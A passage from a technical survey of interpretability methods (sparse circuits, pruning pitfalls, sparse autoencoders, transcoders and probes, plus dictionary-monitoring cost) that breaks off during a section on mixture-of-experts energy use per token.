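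Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them. A misleading comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. When they lengthened nested lists, the intact model increasingly predicted a single bracket as the averaged signal fell. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is the paper's strongest evidence that an inspector can learn something new from a circuit, because the researchers predicted the failures before seeing them and tested long lists on the intact model. The result for dense models is only suggestive. They may average brackets in the same way, or they may fail on long lists for another reason, such as because their training data contained few of them.

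The circuit is also less isolated than it looks in its diagram, since its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges, because these seemed to duplicate other parts of the network or to matter little. They tested one case by replacing a later layer's contribution with a rescaled copy of an earlier layer's. This raised the model's loss by 0.0007, while removing the contribution altogether raised it by 0.004.

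### Circuits that pruning can invent

Pruning can also produce a circuit that does a task in a way the intact model doesn't. Suppose four nodes contribute 2, 1, −1 and −2 to the score for an answer. In the intact model these contributions cancel. If the search deletes the two negative nodes, the total becomes 3, and the pruned model favours an answer that the intact model didn't. Gao and colleagues repeated their search 256 times for every combination of model and task to find the best settings, so there were many chances to find useful deletions.

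A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested how serious this problem is in a replication study, public by February 2026. The researcher trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them on three language tasks. The main result held for two of the tasks, where the sparse models had smaller circuits even when measured in nodes instead of edges. For the third, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest.

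One task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The researcher then changed the right answers to nonsense: "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. No sensible language model does this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes. This difference offers some reassurance, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit.

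Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the intact model. In one, pruning had removed the nodes that direct an attention head's attention, so the head, which normally attends back to the name, attended to every token equally. The circuit still worked because it had kept only values that are large for names and close to zero for other words. In another, a node that was positive for male names in the intact model was negative for female names after pruning. An inspector who labelled the node from the pruned model would mislabel what it does in the intact one.

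The clearest test used sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the final pronoun refers to the first person. In all the sentences used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the answer by picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. That strategy fails when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have relied on the first name. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. These circuits used the wrong strategy, and an auditor who relied on one would mispredict the model on every such sentence.

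In one important difference from the original, the replication replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though even the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. LayerNorm, the step that could also undo SoLU's suppression, was another source of false success. Pruning shrinks activations, so LayerNorm amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Fixing LayerNorm's scale at its original value made circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

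The researcher's conclusion applies only to the pruning method. Sparse training might still make models easier to understand, and no one has tested whether sparse models have smaller circuits under a more faithful method. Some of the original checks also guard against the worst cases. The nonsense circuit would fail the necessity test, because the intact model doesn't do the nonsense task, so deleting the circuit from it couldn't damage its performance on that task. But a circuit with a missing attention pattern could pass, since its value nodes matter in the intact model too.

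Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, the model must still work when an inspector replaces the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with one from any other text, not just with the average. It must also still work when the inspector swaps any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing. The circuits passed the swapping test on only some tasks, and in early experiments the replacement test was much harder to pass than the test with averages.

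### Whether two models share a circuit

Researchers also compare circuits, for example to learn whether a sparse model solves a task the same way as a dense one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that the answer can depend on how researchers break ties. They trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero, which is far less sparse than a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand.

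For each model, the researchers listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists that share eight heads score 8/12, or 0.67. The dense and sparse models scored 0.666, which looks like good evidence of a shared circuit.

But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by choosing the lower-numbered head, which put the same heads on both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common on average. A different scoring method, which produced no ties around the cutoff, gave an overlap of 0.006, compared with 0.005 for randomly drawn lists. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, close to a random baseline of 0.155.

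The models may use the same methods despite the low overlap. Separately trained models could do the same operation in differently numbered heads, and in examples that Sheng and Fu traced, information followed a similar route through different components. Their results show that an overlap score means little without a random baseline and a stated rule for ties.

Other findings in the same study were more stable. Some nodes appeared in a circuit for proofs that combine two rules but not in the circuits for either rule alone. Deleting these nodes from a sparse model cut accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. So researchers can use a circuit to identify parts that matter for a specific skill, even if it isn't the only description of how the model works.

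### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to test sparse models is to study what single weights do in the intact model, rather than studying circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one feed-forward weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model examined these places and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight matters. One program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

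They scored each guess f with two further runs. In one, the weight is active only where f is true, and in the other, only where f is false:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L_0) / (L_off − L_0)

inverse = 1 − (L_not f − L_0) / (L_off − L_0)

Suppose the normal model has a loss L_0 of 2.000, and setting the weight to zero everywhere gives a loss L_off of 2.010. If the loss is 2.001 when the weight is active only where the guess f is true, recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.009 when the weight is active only where f is false, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which here is 0.9. A weight counts as explained if it scores at least 0.75 and f is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without the limit on how often f is true, a guess that was true everywhere would get a perfect score.

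The researchers tested each guess on text the language model had not seen. The stricter test used ten such texts and required a reliably high average.

| Model | Explained on one new text | Explained on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

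These figures are shares of the nonzero weights. The Python model comes from Gao and colleagues, and the two story models come from the replication that criticised their pruning. The figures for one new text match those in an earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. Among the weights with a large effect on the model, 20% to 30% had a good explanation in the sparse models and 0% to 3% in the dense ones.

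The two story models give the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training data. Pruning can't explain the gap between them, because the test changes only one weight and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Part of the gap may still come from the measurement. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from noise, and a dense weight could therefore have a consistent role that this method can't detect.

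Describing a neuron's individual weights can also give more detail than labeling the whole neuron. For example, one neuron in the Python model fires on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the method gave them separate descriptions, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

An inspector can learn from such an explanation when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the calculation. Most of the programs examine a single token or its neighbours. They can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so a weight with that role would count as unexplained. The choice of language model also changed the percentages by up to 30 points, though the four models stayed in the same order. Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test, so nobody could yet use the method to show that a model contains nothing harmful.

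### The cost, and a bridge to dense models

According to Gao and colleagues, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than a dense model of similar ability. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. If a chip multiplies the zeros too, a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand does a thousand multiplications for each useful one.

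Better software could make these sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the efficiency of dense models on any hardware. In his summary of the work, Gao says the method will probably never be used to train leading models directly. The long-term aim is a fully understood model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. That is still far off, because the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists both size and efficiency as open problems.

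Because the models people use will stay dense, Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, linking the two with a "bridge" before each attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The training rewards accurate conversion. It also runs calculations that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises any difference from the dense model's own predictions.

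A bridge lets researchers make a change they can interpret in the sparse model and apply the matching change to the dense model. Suppose a channel in the sparse model is 2 after a double quotation mark and −2 after a single one. Switching from double to single changes the channel by −4. If the decoder connects this channel to two dense activations with weights 0.1 and −0.3, the bridge changes those activations by −0.4 and 1.2.

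The researchers did this with a pair of four-layer models, one sparse and one dense. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then used the bridge to switch its representation of the quote type from double to single. The model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they took code ending in "return True" and set a channel to the activation it has after "while True", which requires a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

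These tests show that the dense model contains a direction with roughly the expected effect, but not that it computes the type of quotation mark in the same steps as the sparse model. The researchers call the results preliminary. To reduce the computation needed, they suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow subject such as deception, where its circuits might support a safety case.

### Splitting the weights of a finished model

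Other researchers have looked for sparse structure in dense weights without training a sparse model first. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each grid of weights W with two sparse grids:

W ≈ A · B

A new set of units sits between A and B. Each unit adds up a few inputs using the weights in A and passes the result to a few outputs through the weights in B. These units can sometimes reproduce a dense grid exactly. For example, a 3 × 3 grid of ones has nine connections, but one unit that adds up the three inputs and sends the sum to all three outputs gives the same result with six.

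Real grids don't split exactly, so the method chooses A and B to keep the error small on typical activations. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward grids in GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. The errors built up over the layers and gave a loss of 3.90. Training the nonzero weights further lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, and the model trained from scratch used 2.9 billion, about 140 times as many.

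The comparison doesn't count the training of GPT-2, though an inspector who starts with a finished model doesn't have to train it. The sparse model was also a mild version of the original idea, with about 32% of its weights nonzero and no limit on activations. It trained on fewer tokens than the 35 billion in the OpenAI team's dataset. On two of four tasks, circuits from the two approaches were about equally good. On the other two, deleting the sparse model's circuit had almost no effect, while deleting the decomposed model's circuit still damaged performance.

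These circuits seem to stay small because A and B are sparse. When Yan and colleagues split a grid exactly into two dense ones, the resulting circuits needed more connections to reach the same performance. They have applied their method to a model as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but only to one grid at a time. They warn that the new units can interact and don't always have a single meaning.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights according to when the model needs them. They write each grid of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each reading one direction in the input and writing one direction in the output. The pieces can outnumber the grid's rows and columns, so each feature in superposition can have its own piece. The researchers train the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. The sparsity is in how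 many pieces the model uses at a time, though each piece may be full of nonzero numbers.

Their method also addresses the main weakness of pruning. In the earlier example, four nodes pushed with strengths 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the pruning search could create a preference by deleting the right two. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same whichever unneeded pieces are removed, wholly or in part, and during training they search for the removals that change the output most. Labeling all four nodes unneeded would fail this test, because removing only the −2 node leaves a push of 2, even though removing all four changes nothing.

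They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Most of the pieces had recognisable roles, and some spanned several attention heads, which a head-by-head inspection would have missed. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, with the expected effect. But when Yan and colleagues tested the method as a rival to their own, they couldn't get it to reproduce a single GPT-2 grid accurately enough for a fair comparison of circuits.

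## Sparse dictionaries that translate dense activations

Researchers can interpret a trained model without changing its weights by translating its activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Ideally, each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary would match one feature that the dense model stores in superposition. The translation could be wrong, however, and nobody has a list of the model's real features to check it against.

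### Rewriting one activation as three features

In the earlier formula, x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec, the encoder weights W_enc give every dictionary entry a score, and each column of the decoder weights W_dec is one entry's direction. Training minimises the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

This loss does not reward entries for being understandable to people. Researchers hope that understandable entries will emerge anyway, because the network may use only a few at a time.

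Suppose a model represents a token as x = (5, 1, 2, 2.2), and an autoencoder has six entries, with K = 3 and all b terms set to zero. Each entry's score is half the dot product of its direction with x.

| Entry | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Law | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Question | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Sport | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1.6 | 0 |
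| Past tense | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Number | (0, 0, 1, −1) | −0.1 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 · (1, 1, 0, 0) + 2.1 · (0, 0, 1, 1) + 2 · (1, −1, 0, 0) = (5, 1, 2.1, 2.1), with a squared error of 0.02. An inspector can read the four unlabelled numbers as a legal question in French. TopK removes "sport" and "past tense", which score fairly high only because their directions overlap with those of the other three features.

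Instead of a TopK step, early autoencoders added a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the activations, which also weakens the features that remain active. For a single entry with activation z and correct value a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 a correct value of 3 becomes 2.8. TopK avoids this shrinkage, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. Two other common designs are JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each entry, and BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active entries over a batch of tokens.

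### Imitating a layer instead of copying its output

A transcoder has the same structure but a different task. It receives a feed-forward layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y:

ŷ = W_out · TopK(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

L = average of ‖y − ŷ‖²

An autoencoder trained on the same layer receives y and only has to return y, so it can do this perfectly without learning anything about how the layer works. For example, the earlier four-neuron ReLU layer turns (2, 1) into (6, 5) and (−2, −1) into (5, −2). An autoencoder with the entries (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and K = 2 can reproduce all of the layer's outputs exactly, though none of its entries is a direction that any neuron writes.

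A transcoder can't use this shortcut. The first output number is positive for both inputs, but any weighted sum of the inputs that is positive for (2, 1) is negative for (−2, −1). So, leaving aside the constants, no single entry that writes (1, 0) can work for both inputs. The transcoder needs different entries for different inputs, as the layer itself does.

### A test against known neurons

The Sparse Transformer, whose layers let only eight neurons fire per token, allows a direct comparison because researchers know which directions its neurons write. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on its middle layer. For each neuron's output vector v_i, they found the most similar dictionary direction r_j and averaged the results:

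score = average over i of max_j cos(v_i, r_j)

The transcoder scored a cosine of 0.709 (an angle of about 45 degrees) and the autoencoder 0.465 (about 62 degrees), so neither method recovered the typical neuron precisely. For comparison, 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24. The transcoder also had a lower normalised error, 0.01 compared with 0.038.

A perfect dictionary was possible, because every output of the layer is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, and the autoencoder had 8,192 entries and K = 8. Training didn't produce it. With K changed to 4 or 16, or with other sparsity rules, the autoencoder scored between 0.365 and 0.469 and the transcoder between 0.559 and 0.720, with three training runs for each setting.

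The test also suited the transcoder because a Sparse Transformer layer has almost the same structure. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the transcoder kept its advantage when the two used different sparsity rules, but the rest of their structure still matched. The advantage could be smaller in most current models, which use gated layers. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) supports the ranking on other models, where transcoders generally scored higher for readability than sparse autoencoders with the same number of entries and equal reconstruction loss.

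### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers usually report how much of the variation in activations a dictionary captures:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. In a separate study by an overlapping team, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. With about 160 active entries per token, explained variance ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, which leaves 11% to 19% of the variation outside the dictionary. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* describes this remainder as "dark matter" that may contain features the dictionary missed.

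The missing features are likely to be rare ones. A feature of strength c that is active on a share p of tokens adds roughly p · c² to the variance, so omitting a rare feature barely increases the autoencoder's error. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations that combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000, so a common feature could add about 20,000 times as much variance as a rare one. Four types of autoencoder, each with the correct number of dictionary entries, explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

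When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK closely matched only three of the 3,200, yet explained about 67% of the variance. Reasonably good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features, so an auditor can't conclude from a small error that nothing important is missing.

### Entries that absorb, split and change

Some entries fail to activate on inputs they seem to cover, a problem called absorption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an entry for words starting with S that does not activate on "short". Describing "short" would normally take two entries, one for the initial letter and one for the word. If the "short" entry's direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction, one entry is enough, and the autoencoder can use the free place for something else. Someone using the "starts with S"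 entry as a detector would then miss "short" without warning. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* found similar absorption in transcoders, though the measurements were noisy.

Entries also split as dictionaries grow. An entry that fires on "bank" in every sense may become separate entries for investment banks and river banks, which helps an inspector. It may also split into entries for particular words, but that doesn't help.

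Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce different dictionaries. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, often fewer than half the features stay the same. Common, clear features tend to be more stable than rare ones. One reason for the differences is that an activation can have several equally short descriptions. The first two numbers in the example, (5, 1), equal 3 · (1, 1) + 2 · (1, −1), but also 4 · (1, 0) + 1 · (1, 1). Both descriptions use two entries and have no error, so their loss is the same. Some researchers have addressed this by retraining the language model together with the autoencoder and keeping the dictionary directions at right angles. That makes the description unique, but it changes the model being inspected.

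### Dictionaries that start random and stay nearly random

If good scores show that an autoencoder has found real features, a dictionary with random parts should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines for *Sanity Checks*. One fixes the decoder directions at random values, and another fixes the encoder weights. The third lets the decoder directions move, but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

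| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one entry | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test measures whether the best single entry can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language its people speak, stay the same. In an automatic readability test like the one for the Sparse Transformer's neurons, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90, and the version whose decoder directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88.

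These results are a serious problem for the usual metrics. In a dictionary with 73,728 entries, some will match almost any concept by chance. But the paper's summary compares 0.69 with 0.72 for probing and 0.73 with 0.72 for editing, taking each baseline figure from whichever baseline did best on that test. No single baseline in the table matches the trained dictionary on both tests. Across all layers and models, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

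The closest baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The baseline's encoder can also learn when each entry should fire, which is what the readability test measures. Fixing the encoder at random is a stricter restriction, and it left only about 30% of entries scoring above 0.7 for readability. However, raising the decoder's minimum similarity to its starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the probing score only to 0.637 and the editing score only to 0.681.

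Two of the three editing comparisons provide little evidence. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, both trained and random dictionaries scored between 0.48 and 0.54. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

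### Where plain probes do as well

A more practical test is whether dictionaries help with a job people need done. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B to answer 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline came from the front page. Some classifiers used up to 128 dictionary entries, while others, including ordinary logistic regression, used the raw activations.

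For each question, the researchers picked the classifier that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, so that no method could look good merely because someone picked its best test score afterwards. They then compared the results with and without dictionary-based classifiers among the candidates. A dictionary-based classifier was selected for 14 of the 113 questions, but including these classifiers slightly lowered average performance. Including them also didn't improve average performance when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. When the training data was deliberately mislabelled, a direct comparison showed no advantage over logistic regression.

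Dictionary entries often did worse on unfamiliar text. One entry detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations the entry's AUC fell to 0.64, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. An inspector would not have known this from the entry's label, "mentions of living rooms".

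Earlier work had found a small advantage for autoencoders when pooling information from every token in a passage. Kantamneni and colleagues first got a similar result, in which dictionary-based classifiers outperformed ordinary ones on 19.6% of datasets. That share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary classifiers a good way to pool tokens.

### Finding a feature and predicting its effect

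Researchers usually find features by looking for entries that are active when a behaviour occurs. They then often switch an entry off or strengthen it to change the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that a high score for association with a behaviour doesn't guarantee that changing the entry will affect that behaviour. In the paper's simplest example, two activations always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. The first therefore predicts the output perfectly, even though changing it alone has no effect on the output.

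Guo and colleagues define the effect of a small change to the activations as

α = average of Δ · ∇F

where Δ is the change and ∇F is the slope of the model's output with respect to each activation. One backward pass through the model per prompt gives the slopes. They compared this estimate with predictions from linear probes on four pairs of models and dictionaries. When removing an entry changed the output, the slopes predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probes.

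Part of this gap arises because the probes read only the last token. They therefore predicted no change for entries that fire only on earlier tokens, and the comparison counts such predictions as wrong. But the probes also exaggerated the size of effects. For entries chosen by one discovery method, the estimated effect was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's figure. Predictions based on slopes were also badly off for most entries when the researchers strengthened the entries to five times their maximum normal activation.

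An entry that is active during deception may be a sign of deception without causing it. Guo and colleagues still recommend using discovery scores to find candidate entries, as long as researchers measure the effect of each intervention separately.

### The case for searching without labels

Defenders of autoencoders can accept most of these results. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already suspect that a concept matters, whereas a dictionary provides candidate concepts without anyone specifying them first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise recommends autoencoders for open-ended discovery and probes or other supervised methods for concepts that researchers have already chosen.

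Kantamneni and colleagues made such discoveries in their experiments. In one dataset, classifiers had to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. One dictionary entry did this well but fired mainly on punctuation, which led the researchers to a flaw in the data. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another entry led them to sentences with wrong labels. Logistic regression could also reveal both problems, but the researchers noticed them first through the dictionary. Public websites also already describe many entries, and a dictionary can separate properties that a single classifier would combine.

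This defence is convincing for finding concepts in a model, but not for ruling them out. An investigator can test an entry that looks important by checking whether removing it removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else, so a false lead only wastes time. But as with the SoLU models, failing to find an entry for a dangerous concept proves little, because rare features are the easiest to miss and the least stable between training runs.

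### The cost of running a dictionary beside a model

An autoencoder adds computation for every token it processes. Scoring D entries on a vector of n numbers takes D · n multiplications. Rebuilding the vector from the K active entries takes only K · n, and a monitor that only lists active features can skip that step. A dense model needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, ignoring the part of attention that grows with text length. The table applies these estimates to dictionaries used by Korznikov and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, each attached to a single layer.

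| Model | Dictionary entries | Added multiplications per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 73,728 | 170 million | 6.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 131,072 | 537 million | 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | 59 million | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | 470 million | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,048,576 | 3.8 billion | 41% |

Gemma-2-2B represents each token as 2,304 numbers, so encoding a token with a dictionary of 73,728 features takes about 170 million multiplications (73,728 × 2,304) at each layer. Covering all 26 layers would take about 4.4 billion, or 1.7 times the model's own work, counting one multiplication for each of its roughly 2.6 billion weights. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the ratio is about 2.1. These figures count arithmetic and don't measure electricity use.

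A dictionary adds proportionally more computation to mixture-of-experts models, because they use less computation per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3.3 billion weights per token and represents each token as 2,048 numbers. A dictionary with a million entries, the size that Zhuo and colleagues used, would add more than 60% to the model's computation per token if applied to one layer.

A deployer could run the dictionary on a sample of conversations or use a smaller dictionary, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests for monitoring. Watching a fixed list of entries takes far less computation. TopK has to score every entry to find the highest, but JumpReLU gives each entry its own threshold, so a monitor can calculate only the entries it needs. For 100 entries on Gemma-2-2B, that is about 230,000 multiplications per token, less than 0.01% of the model's computation. But 100 linear probes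 would take the same amount of computation, and a monitor limited to known entries can no longer be used to discover unknown ones.

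## Energy per token when only some experts run

The estimates for running a dictionary beside a model counted multiplications, but a chip also uses electricity to fetch weights from memory before it can multiply by them. A mixture-of-experts model always saves arithmetic, but how much fetching it saves depends on how many tokens the chip processes at once. This is one reason studies disagree about whether these models save energy.

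### Arithmetic and memory traffic

For each token, a dense model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 2N operations for N weights. An expert model needs about 2N_active, where

N_active = N_shared + N_experts / s

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the cost of running language models by separating the weights that every token uses from those in the experts. N_shared counts the weights that every token uses, such as those for attention, and N_experts counts the weights in all the experts. The number of experts in a layer divided by the number that run is s.

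Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs 8 experts per layer for each token, or one in 16 (s = 16). Each expert has 768 neurons, connected to a vector of 2,048 numbers by three weight matrices with 4.7 million weights in total. Together, the experts hold about 29 billion weights, and the rest of the model holds about 1.5 billion. One token therefore uses 1.5 + 29/16 ≈ 3.3 billion weights and takes 6.6 billion operations. A dense model with 32 billion weights takes 64 billion operations per token, about ten times as many.

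Memory traffic works differently because tokens can share it. A server handles many requests together and generates one new token for each at every step. Ideally, the chip reads a weight once per step, however many tokens need it. At 2 bytes per weight, the chip reads 64 gigabytes per step for the dense model, which works out to 64 gigabytes per token with one request running and 1 gigabyte per token with 64 requests.

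Erdil's simplest case is a dense model on one chip with short texts. The time per token is the larger of these two terms:

p · N / (b · R) for reading the weights

2N / C for arithmetic

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, b is the number of tokens in the batch, R is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, and C is the number of operations it performs per second. A larger batch reduces the reading time per token but not the arithmetic time. The two terms are equal at b = p · C / (2R). For a chip that reads 8 trillion bytes and performs 2.25 quadrillion operations per second, with 2-byte weights, this is a batch of about 280 tokens. In smaller batches, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

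*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chip draws static power at all times, so it uses electricity even while it waits. Memory traffic matters most while a model generates text. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which mainly takes arithmetic, but generates its answer one token at a time, which takes more memory traffic.

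### How many experts a batch reads

In an expert model, two tokens share a read only if they use the same expert. Take one expert in a layer of n. A token chooses it with probability 1/s and passes it over with probability 1 − 1/s. If b tokens choose independently, they all pass it over with probability (1 − 1/s)^b, and the chip doesn't have to read it. Adding this up over all the experts gives the expected number read:

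n · (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b)

Suppose each token activates 8 of a layer's 128 experts, chosen at random and independently of other tokens. One token then uses 8 experts, 16 tokens use an average of about 82 different experts, and 64 tokens use about 126, nearly the whole layer.

Reading 126 experts for a batch of 64 tokens takes less energy per token than reading 8 experts for a single token, because the batch shares the reads and the number per token falls from 8 to about 2. Each token uses 8 experts, which makes 512 uses spread over 126 experts, so each read serves about 4 tokens, compared with all 64 in a dense model.

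The formula assumes that every expert is equally likely to run and that tokens choose independently. Erdil notes that this isn't true of designs such as DeepSeek-V3, which has shared experts that run on every token. In *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models*, Pina and De Silva (2026) counted the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B reads in practice and found far fewer than the formula predicts.

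| Tokens in batch | Experts read, formula | Experts read, measured | Tokens per read, formula | Tokens per read, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 82 | 49.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 112 | 63.9 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 126 | 76.6 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

Real tokens share experts more often than the formula assumes, so it overstates the memory traffic. The test used only text from WikiText, however. A batch that mixes code, medical questions and Chinese might have less overlap, since Zhou and colleagues found that different kinds of text use different neurons.

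Pina and De Silva also measured energy use on two Nvidia RTX A6000 chips. It fell from 3.79 joules per token in batches of 16 to 1.54 in batches of 64. Multiplying by batch size gives 61 and 99 joules per step, so four times as many tokens took only 1.6 times as much energy. That is close to the 1.55-fold rise in experts read, as one would expect if reading experts used most of the energy. The match doesn't prove this, because other energy uses also changed with batch size.

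A server can reduce the number of experts it reads by making tokens share them. Under a rule called OEA, each token keeps its few highest-scoring experts and fills its remaining places only with experts that some token in the batch has kept. Suppose each token uses two experts, and the experts' scores put them in the order 1, 2, 4 for token A and 4, 1, 2 for token B. Under ordinary routing, the server reads experts 1, 2 and 4. Under OEA, if each token keeps only its highest-scoring expert, both tokens use experts 1 and 4, so the server reads only those two.

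In batches of 64, OEA cut the number of experts read by 31% and the energy per token by 18%. The model's most likely next token changed in about 8% of cases, but in batches of 16, accuracy on two benchmarks changed no more than chance would explain. OEA also makes a model harder to audit, because the experts that process a token now depend on the other requests in the batch. An auditor who replays a prompt alone may see different experts run.

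### Measurements on data-centre chips

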